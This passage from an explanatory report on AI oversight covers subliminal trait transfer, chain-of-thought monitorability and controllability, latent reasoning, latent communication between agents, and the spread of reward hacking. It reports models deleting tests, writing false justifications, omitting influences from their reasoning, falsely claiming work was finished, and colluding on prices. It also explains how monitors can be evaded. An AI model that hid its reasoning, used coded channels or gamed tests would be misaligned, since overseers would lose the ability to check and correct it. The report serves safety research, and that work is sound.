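Researchers also disputed whether the effect would matter in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights and leaving the rest unchanged. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that this depends on the amount of data. With about 26,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible add-on named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student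 with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, the student with all its weights trained also acquired a strong preference for cats. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training and larger datasets both favour the hidden preference because it is a simple way to account for the data.

### A surplus without intent

Subliminal learning is a hard case for the no-surplus guarantee because it can happen even when the filter works as intended. The filter checks what the data means to a reader, and the lists contain only numbers. Whether they carry anything more depends on the receiver. The same lists can be harmless to an engineer and nearly harmless to an unrelated model, yet give a closely related model a new preference.

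To test for such a surplus, developers therefore need to train a copy of the actual receiver with the method they intend to use later, and compare it with a copy trained on data from a teacher without the trait. They also need a test that reveals the trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave their own name, "Qwen", when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite in answers to everyday requests. A developer who does not know which trait to look for could easily miss it.

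The teacher doesn't have to deceive anyone for this to happen. In the basic experiment, nobody tells the teacher that a student exists or gives it a reason to send a message. The instruction to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of many tokens, including numbers, and training the student to imitate the numbers reproduces part of the instruction's effect in the student. Blank and colleagues found that students learn even random steering vectors, which have no meaning.

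A developer could therefore establish that a model has no plan to hide anything and still not know whether its text carries a surplus. Finding a surplus would not be evidence of deception either. Some of a misaligned coding agent's aims might pass to a successor through saved sessions that contain only competent, honest work. So far, there is evidence of this kind of transfer for preferences, skills, broad misalignment and cheating at a game. Dubiński and colleagues chose such stand-ins because more complex forms of misalignment, such as a hidden loyalty, are hard to produce and measure reliably.

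## Written reasoning as a monitored channel

Researchers have tested the chain of thought more thoroughly than any other channel that people can read. Leading developers now train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they act or answer, and a monitor can read that text while the model works. Monitoring helps only if the reasoning behind dangerous behaviour appears in the text. The best-known argument that it does comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI.

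### The argument from necessity

The most serious harms, such as breaking into a well-defended network or secretly copying its own weights out, require a model to plan many steps ahead, with each step depending on the results of earlier ones. The model therefore needs working memory to hold intermediate results. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models, can keep up a long series of dependent steps only by using its chain of thought as that memory. People can usually read the chain of thought, because the model learned to write from human text and tends to use words as people do. If all of this is true, a model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing down at least part of its reasoning.

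The claim about working memory follows from the structure of a transformer, which is a stack of layers that each do a small, fixed amount of calculation. A token enters at the bottom, and its activations pass upwards from layer to layer. Each layer can also use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up the stack and forwards through the text, but never down the stack. The next token comes out at the top and then enters at the bottom, and the process repeats.

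Suppose a network has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem needs 1,000 steps in a row. The network can do at most 100 steps in one pass through its layers. To continue, it has to get its result back to the first layer, and the only thing that returns there is the token it has just written. It needs at least ten passes, so it has to write at least nine intermediate tokens. Usually it will need to write many more, because a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries less than 18 bits.

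A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because it gives the network more tokens to process in parallel but still only 100 steps in a row for each. A string of dots doesn't help either, because it doesn't carry the result back to the network's first step.

On an easier problem, 60 steps may be enough for the network to find the answer in one pass, and the text it writes beforehand may then have no influence on that answer. Researchers can check this by replacing an intermediate result in the text. The final answer will usually change if the model relies on that result, and will stay the same if it doesn't.

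Models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to monitor another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor could be far more effective when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs, even if it was the weaker model. But reasoning in writing when it isn't needed is only a habit, which a model could lose without becoming less capable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore treats this habit as a less reliable basis for monitoring than a need to reason in writing.

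Schulz (2025) turned the argument into an outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A developer would have to show that the model has no dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would detect any dangerous abilities the chain of thought gives it. Reasoning in activations threatens the case because it leaves no text for the monitor to read. Schulz also considers text that no longer means what it seems to, which can happen when the model's language drifts, when it hides content on purpose, or when it reasons in ways that are alien to people.

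The argument has two acknowledged gaps. First, it is unclear whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, and they may need less of it as people trust models with more important tasks. A model that approves a faulty release with a single "yes" may not have to work anything out. Second, even on a hard task, the chain of thought may contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning. For example, a coding agent might list many servers and the software they run, which would be equally useful for maintenance and for an attack.

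### Whether models mention a hint

In April 2025, Anthropic tested how often reasoning models' chains of thought include what influenced their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some of the hints were deliberately wrong. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought included that fact.

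Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Some prompts told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. Claude mentioned these more worrying hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models were not leaving them out to save space.

Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its written reasoning to describe its reasoning more faithfully. Faithfulness at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but it then levelled off at 28% on one set and 20% on the other, even with much more training. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most test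 scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

These results weaken the case for relying on a model's habit of explaining itself. They are much weaker evidence on whether hard tasks require written reasoning, because a model can easily follow a hint in a single pass through its layers. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. It also found that models were less likely to mention hints on harder questions. This is consistent with the necessity argument, which implies only that the text will contain steps the model needs, because a model that has a hint doesn't need to write down where its answer came from.

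### OpenAI's monitorability tests

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), measured whether a monitor can predict something specific about a model's behaviour, without requiring that the text be faithful. Their suite, built at OpenAI, has 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments. The main difficulty was establishing the right answer for each test, and they did this in three ways:

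- Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model. In one, a patient's own diagnosis appears among the symptoms.
- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with a small number of known solutions. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of those solutions in its reasoning.
- Outcome tests use behaviour that the researchers can confirm independently. If a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated.

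The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test in 100 of 1,000 runs. If the monitor catches 80 of these, its true positive rate is 0.8. If it correctly clears 810 of the 900 honest runs, its true negative rate is 0.9, and the score is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 90% of these runs but score 0 × 1 = 0. A monitor that always raised an alarm would also score 0, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how often the agent misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how many false alarms staff would face. If the agent misbehaved in only one run in 10,000, the monitor in the example would still score 0.72, but it would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every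 real case it caught.

Intervention tests need a different version of the true positive rate, because nobody can tell whether the intervention caused a particular answer. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the cases in which the model picked that answer with the hint present. Guan and colleagues give the monitor full credit on this part of the score if it detects the hint's influence in at least that share of cases. This standard is lenient because the true share could be higher. It would be 94% if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed among four answers.

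Most of the models Guan and colleagues tested were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and final answers, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. The clearest failures came in tasks that were impossible because a tool or some information was missing, where models sometimes produced false claims that the work was finished. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie probably needs no written reasoning, so this result fits the necessity argument.

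Developers can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is about as capable, and its longer reasoning makes it much easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power in total. Guan and colleagues also improved detection in many environments by asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), they released most of the datasets, so people outside OpenAI can run many of the tests.

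At the time, reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability much. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that it can increase monitorability when the rewards come from answers that a program can check, probably because training made the models' reasoning narrower and more predictable. But training on very hard problems produced almost no gain, and allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes reduced the gain even when the model's performance improved.

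### Whether models can control their reasoning text

A model that can choose what to write in its chain of thought could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability, which it calls controllability. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words.

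The 13 models tested were very bad at this, and the leading ones followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but all models did worse when they reasoned for longer. The controllability of one small open model fell by more than 90% during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them made only a slight difference.

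OpenAI found this reassuring but noted that the tasks were only a stand-in for what it wanted to know. Writing in lowercase at a user's request differs from hiding a plan, and a model may control some features of its text much better than others. OpenAI described the test as an early warning and said it would publish results for new models.

### The reversal in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable and much more controllable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested the model separately.

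| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI: samples that followed the instruction | Not reported | 48% | 93% |
| AISI: length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | Not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compares texts of similar length because short texts are easier for a model to control, so comparing texts of different lengths would favour models that write less. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, without working out the answer in its written reasoning.

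The last row of the table is the most relevant to the necessity argument. AISI gave the models competition mathematics problems and had them answer without a chain of thought. It measured difficulty by how long a problem would take a person. Astra solved about half of the problems that take people roughly half an hour, and its figure is more than eight times Sol's. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high. If the figure is even roughly right, many tasks that would once have required a model to write down its reasoning no longer do.

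Astra was less monitorable than Sol mostly because it wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed on average across the suite when OpenAI compared longer texts, but it remained in two environments, including the one with the patient's own diagnosis. The diagnosis changed Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the diagnosis. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but one that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

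AISI found that people could still generally understand Astra's reasoning, although it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI did not have time to test the model as an agent, and it made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall. AISI had planned to rely on the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides to users, but up to 80% of these were missing in long cybersecurity runs.

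OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes avoid detection when instructed to, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model can hide reasoning it needs. The necessity argument therefore still seems to hold for tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, although fewer tasks now require it.

On 10 November, OpenAI published a study of what causes these changes. OpenAI found that models that predict text better after pretraining (those with lower perplexity) also reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Neither ability perfectly predicts monitorability, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

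Falling perplexity is a particularly awkward cause of lost monitorability because developers work to achieve it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled evidence that lower perplexity consistently comes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. If so, developers would lose some monitorability just by improving perplexity, even if they made no mistakes and changed nothing else.

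The finding about reinforcement learning also differs from OpenAI's March result, in which more reinforcement learning made a small model much less controllable. OpenAI staff have said that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. A measurement on one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the next.

AISI reached a similar conclusion to OpenAI's from its own tests of new models. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, Taylor and colleagues had described readable reasoning as the most informative signal available to monitors, but likely to erode. In their 2 December report, they found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

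### Training pressure on the text

Developers can also make the chain of thought less informative by rewarding or penalising what it contains. Suppose a coding agent earns an average of 0.5 points for an honest attempt at a hard task and 1 point for deleting the failing test, because the automatic scorer doesn't detect the deletion. The developers add a monitor that reads the chain of thought and deducts 1 point if it finds evidence of cheating.

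| What the agent does | What its chain of thought reveals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | Nothing suspicious | 0.5 |
| Deletes the test | The deletion | 0 |
| Deletes the test | Nothing suspicious | 1 |

The developers wanted to move the agent from the second row to the first, but training reinforces whichever behaviour gets the most reward. If the agent ever cheats without mentioning it, that behaviour gets the highest reward and becomes more common, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The change is easy to learn when the agent doesn't need the text to do the task, since leaving out a sentence about deleting a test doesn't make the test harder to delete. It should be harder to learn when the agent needs the sentence to do the task.

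OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that rewarding only the outcome does not directly reward a model for hiding misaligned aims in its chain of thought. OpenAI hid the chains of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly because, if users could read them, the company might have had to train the chains of thought to look acceptable.

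Training pressure can still affect the chain of thought indirectly. The same weights usually produce both the chain of thought and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also warns that if developers use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks and fix each one it reveals, over time the remaining flaws will be those that models exploit without saying so. Pachocki adds that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

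In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown chains of thought to some of the graders that scored its models during reinforcement learning, which broke its own policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Instant and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on chains of thought would reduce monitorability, and it kept the policy. Anthropic has also reported accidentally exposing chains of thought to training pressure.

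Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how such a check could miss serious damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of training episodes. Suppose the model had originally mentioned a misaligned aim in 0.1% of its chains of thought, and the grader taught it to stop mentioning it but changed nothing else about its reasoning. Its score on a general monitorability test would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The review acknowledges that staff may have read enough transcripts to know that the model never mentioned such aims, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm this.

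### Reasoning in activations

The necessity argument depends on a limit in the design of transformers, and developers can change that design. In latent reasoning, which researchers often call "neuralese", a model works through intermediate steps in its activations without writing them down. This limits how much of a single model's reasoning a chain-of-thought monitor can see. The same idea can apply to messages between models.

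One way to build such a model is to feed activations from the last layer back into the first layer in place of a token. This removes the bottleneck almost completely. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, more than 3,000 times what a single token can carry, and nobody can read it as text.

Another way is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, which runs the activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. In the earlier example, a network with 100 layers had to write something down at least nine times to complete 1,000 steps. With two passes through its layers per token, it can do 200 steps at a time and has to write only four times. With ten passes, it would not have to write anything before answering.

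Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth and that this made its reasoning less visible. Several AI safety researchers were alarmed, and one wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputed the report. It agreed that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this was not intentional. Pachocki said publicly that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. OpenAI says that Astra uses only limited recurrent depth and that it is harder to monitor mostly because it is more intelligent.

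The two sides therefore disagree more about how much the technique matters than about whether Astra uses it. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that can reason privately without limit. This relieved several researchers who had criticised OpenAI. Others replied that what Astra can do without writing has improved more than the earlier trend would predict, so something besides general progress must have changed. OpenAI's November study gives them some support because it lists architectural changes among the causes of better reasoning without a chain of thought. But it is not clear how much a given increase in depth should help, and OpenAI has not published enough about the design for outsiders to work it out.

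OpenAI's explanation would in some ways be worse news than its critics', because a developer can remove a loop from the next model but can't easily give up making models more intelligent. The critics worry mainly about future models, since a company that has started to use recurrent depth can increase it whenever that improves performance. The experts whom AISI interviewed in May disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on chains of thought, and say their work would have been much harder if the models had reasoned in activations.

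### Training models to be more monitorable

Some evidence suggests that developers can reverse the decline by training for informative reasoning. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, an early version of the paper by Anwar and colleagues, proposes adding two rewards to the usual one for completing the task.

The more direct method rewards the model when a monitor that reads its chain of thought reaches the correct verdict, rather than penalising the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. In the earlier example, an agent that deleted a test would earn the reward if it said so, but not if it concealed the deletion, because the monitor would then wrongly clear it. The method works only where developers already know whether the model misbehaved.

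The other method, which needs no such knowledge, rewards a chain of thought for making the model's final output easier to predict. Suppose the output is a program, and someone who has seen only the prompt would give that program a probability of 1 in 64, while someone who has also read the reasoning would give it 1 in 4. The reasoning raises the probability by a factor of 16, a gain of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Empty or irrelevant text would gain nothing.

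Anwar and colleagues tested both methods in several environments, including coding tasks in which a model could cheat on the tests. Both methods made the monitor significantly more accurate. The reasoning stayed informative even with the monitor's penalty in place, so the penalty reduced cheating on tasks with a flawed reward.

A weakness of the method that needs no labels is that reasoning can make the output much easier to predict without revealing anything about the deleted test. The reward still helped the monitor in these experiments, but a model with a reason to conceal one particular thing might earn the reward this way.

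Both methods also put direct pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI's policy is meant to avoid. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says that some ways of supervising the reasoning might improve safety enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, and that an absolute ban could exclude useful methods. Anthropic's experiment with hints suggests that something more deliberate than ordinary training is needed, since rewarding only correct answers stopped helping at 28% and 20%. Pachocki hopes that OpenAI can make its models more monitorable by better understanding how different training objectives interact, and by combining chain-of-thought monitors with ones that read activations.

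Even a successful method would not make a model need to write out its reasoning. A model trained to explain itself may do so reliably in the situations its training covered, but if it can do the task without writing anything down, it explains itself only out of habit. To rely on that habit, developers would need evidence that it persists when the model has something to hide, and none of these experiments involved a model with misaligned aims of its own.

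## Messages between AI systems

A model's chain of thought is recorded in one log, where a developer can run a monitor on it. Agents that work in teams also send each other messages, which no person reads unless someone arranges it, because the agents can keep working without a human reader.

Most of these messages are text. In a structured call, one agent uses another like a tool, sending a request in a fixed format and getting a result back. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has a tool for handing subtasks to other agents. Agents also leave text in shared places, such as a forum, a folder, or the notes attached to each change in a code repository.

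Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and discussed their findings on a shared forum. The team found 266 flaws and produced 27 million tokens, which would take one person about 1,350 hours to read, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so developers have a reason to run teams as well as single agents.

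Companies can monitor teams of AI agents without reading every message. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*, Anthropic monitors patterns in its agents' decisions and interactions without tracking individual conversations. This may reveal a sudden burst of activity but could easily miss a single harmful message that looks routine.

Agents can also coordinate without being given a way to communicate. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without any direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public price list. *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (Liu and Xia, 2026) reports that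 when small learned agents had two channels, monitoring one moved traffic to the other, and monitoring both did not end communication.

### Specialists that may only talk in plain text

One response is to require that AI systems communicate with each other only in ordinary language. A proposal on an online forum about AI risk combined this rule with a ban on language models larger than the largest that existed at the time. Smaller models would each be trained in a separate field, such as biology or computer science, and would work together by exchanging plain text.

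The argument for using a group of specialised models instead of one very large network is that people can read the messages between the models, and change or stop them. Nobody can read what happens inside a very large network, which might be running a dangerous process that no one has noticed. The group might become more capable than any human, but people could still inspect the messages between its members. Specialisation would also make secret coordination harder. A computer science model might invent a hidden code, but it would struggle to teach the code to a biology model that could not have invented it.

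Commenters objected that the proposal assumes a model uses words the way a person does, which may be false. They also argued that a limit on size might make each model harder to understand, because a smaller network has to represent more concepts with the same neurons, and that it would be hard to define which models the ban covers and to punish violations. The author conceded that the proposal does not deal with deception or hidden content, but replied that a hidden message has to be much smaller than the visible text that carries it.

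That reply is correct, but a message as small as the "GO" in the Hugging Face incident may be enough. The incident also gives the proposal some support, because the agents wrote to each other in text and investigators could later work out much of what they had done. Nobody was reading the messages at the time, so they did not prevent the attack.

A team made up of copies of one general model lacks the protection that specialisation provides. Such copies often make the same choices independently. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. One copy may therefore understand a hint from another that means little to an outside reader.

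### Thought registers

The essay *AI Transparency* applies the plain-language rule to the steps of a single model. It starts by imagining that you could read another person's mind faster than they could think, and could disable them at the press of a button. That person could not deliberately harm you, even if they were much more intelligent than you, because people have to build a complicated plan one thought at a time and you would see the plan forming.

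The essay proposes building an AI with the same limitation. All of the model's planning would have to pass through a few thought registers, which are small memories that hold its current thought. Each register would hold a few kilobits of English. At 8 bits per character, 3 kilobits is 375 characters, or roughly 60 words. A person would check each thought and approve the next one.

This is stricter than an ordinary chain of thought, where the model can also use activations from earlier tokens. With registers, each step would pass only English text to the next, so each thought would work like a message between two agents.

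The essay lists several problems with its proposal. The model would probably perform worse. Training might turn the text into gibberish, so developers would need rewards that keep it readable. The text might also acquire a second meaning, although the essay describes this as unlikely if training gives the model no reason to develop one. Finally, the model might form a dangerous plan within a single step. The essay suggests training it to need several steps, which might prevent this.

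A commenter asked whether the model might learn an arbitrary mapping between meanings and sentences. For example, it could use "the weather is mild" to mean "copy the file", and every register would still pass inspection. Two agents that train together can develop the same failure of fidelity, and a small register does not prevent it. The essay's conclusion that deception would become impossible is therefore too strong.

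One step may also be long enough for newer models to form a plan. GPT-6 Astra can do so much mathematics without written reasoning that designers would have to limit the computation in each step as well as the text. The approvals would be a heavy burden too, because a team that produced 27 million tokens would fill a 60-word register about 340,000 times.

### How latent communication works

Some researchers are replacing text messages between models with latent communication, in which one model passes activations or related internal data directly to another. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 such methods and explains their appeal. A model has to generate a text message one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process every token again. Choosing a token also discards information about the alternatives the model considered and how likely each one seemed.

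Many of these methods pass on the model's attention data. For every token, each layer of a transformer computes a key and a value. The model uses the key to determine how relevant that token is to later tokens, and the value contains the information they take from it. The model stores keys and values in a KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that passing on this cache assumes the model's next token depends on the stored keys and values and not directly on the words that produced them. A second copy of the same model can therefore continue from the first copy's cache.

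Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS on this principle. In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and works on it by latent reasoning, for up to 80 steps. A fixed adjustment makes the activations it feeds back in resemble ordinary input.
2. Software copies the planner's cache from every layer.
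3. The software puts this copy in front of the critic's own cache, layer by layer. The critic then continues as if it had already read the question and done the planner's thinking.
4. The critic and the refiner work and hand over in the same way. Only the solver writes anything in words.

A key-value cache sent as a message is much larger than the text it represents. Suppose a model has 36 layers, and in each layer the key and the value for one token contain 1,024 numbers each. That makes 73,728 numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The cache for a 1,000-token text would take up about 147 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the text.

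Copying a cache is still much quicker than writing a message. LatentMAS was on average 4 to 4.3 times as fast as similar teams that used text, and it produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens. On competition mathematics it needed fewer than 50 silent steps, while the text teams typically wrote more than 20,000 tokens. Accuracy improved less. The average gain over text teams was 2.8% in one arrangement of agents and 4.6% in another, and the headline figure of 14.6% comes from a comparison with a single model.

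Different models store their keys and values differently, so one model cannot use another's cache directly. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to translate the sender's cache and merge it with the receiver's. Accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than with text, and the exchange was about 2.5 times as fast on average. In one example, the exchange took 1,596 milliseconds with text, including 1,312 for the sender to write an 80-token message. With caches it took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to merge them.

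### What an auditor sees

When a team of agents communicates in text, an auditor can read the plan, the criticism and the revised version. With LatentMAS, the auditor can read the question and the answer, but the messages in between are several large blocks of numbers. Liu describes a common compromise in the field, which is to use ordinary language for final answers and other output that people need to oversee, and latent communication for the steps between agents. If a model is misaligned, those steps may be the ones an overseer needs to read. For example, a team of coding agents could deliver a working program while exchanging messages about how to get round a test.

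Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that turns the agents' silent steps into text. The text would help engineers find errors, but someone would still have to check whether it conveys the information the next agent acts on.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what the caches contribute by swapping them. In one test, the sender saw four pairs of made-up words, and the receiver had to say which word went with another without having seen the pairs. With the right cache, one model answered every question correctly. With a cache that lacked the relevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about the same as guessing among four options. When it received the cache from a different question, about 64% of its answers matched that question's facts, so the receiver used the information even when it was misleading.

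The results were very different on standard tests that the receiver could solve alone. For models in the Qwen3 family, a cache from the wrong question changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. On a medical exam, a blank cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points but a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver benefited from having a normal cache but hardly at all from its contents. On such tasks, developers who give up a readable record may gain speed, but little accuracy from the sender's thinking. When the sender has facts the receiver lacks, the channel can carry them very well, and an auditor would most want to read those messages.

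Auditors can recover some of the contents with a trained reader. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one to check a cache against the sender's public statement. The reader answered 16 factual questions from the cache, and the method raised an alarm if the answers did not fit the statement. In artificial conversations, it caught 93.1% of messages in which one fact had changed, with false alarms on about 5% of honest messages. A classifier that judged the whole cache, without questions about particular facts, did no better than chance. An auditor therefore has to know what to ask about, whereas someone reading text can notice an unexpected subject. The method also reads only a compressed version of the cache, and deliberately altered messages often passed the check.

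### Transfer between different models

The clearest results so far involve copies of one model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, August 2026) tested whether activations could also pass between models trained by different companies. For each pair, a small network learned to translate one model's activations into the other's. For three pairs of ordinary language models, the translated activations pointed to the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. For a pair that included FLAN-T5, a Google model whose encoder processes text differently, they did no better than guessing.

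In a harder test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated activations while the receiver was generating text, then checked which of the 20 questions the text most resembled. The translated activations influenced the text for only one pair, from Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The text matched the sender's question in 23.3% of trials, compared with none when the activations came from the wrong question. With Mistral-7B as the receiver, activations from either sender had no effect, even though the translation itself had worked well.

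The one success was limited to 7 of 30 trials, and the receiver usually picked up the general subject but not the question. When it received activations from a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cheng and colleagues also found no sign that the released version of Cache-to-Cache could pass on private facts, although they do not dispute its gains on standard tests. At present, then, latent communication works best between copies of the same model, much as subliminal learning does.

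Cárdenas Piepereit warns that direct transfer leaves no text to examine, unlike a misleading or coded message. But agents ordinarily cannot start communicating this way by themselves, because latent communication requires access to the inside of both models. A developer or operator has to build the connection. People therefore still largely decide whether agents communicate in words, and they have to weigh a readable record against a system that may run four times as fast.

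### Cheating that spreads in readable messages

Messages between agents can still be harmful when humans can read them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions.

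| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had checked it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

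Cheating could also start without an example. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and without the sentence.

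The cheats were ordinary code that anyone with the right skills could read. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them went on to cheat. A clear message with no hidden content can therefore spread bad conduct even when a monitor judges it correctly. To prevent that, a gate would have to keep the message from reaching other agents, because labeling it as a violation is not enough.

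Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be true. Agents seem to treat a cheat marked as accepted as permitted, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied it even after it had been rejected.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when the cheat had no label. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In the networks, where submissions had no labels, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

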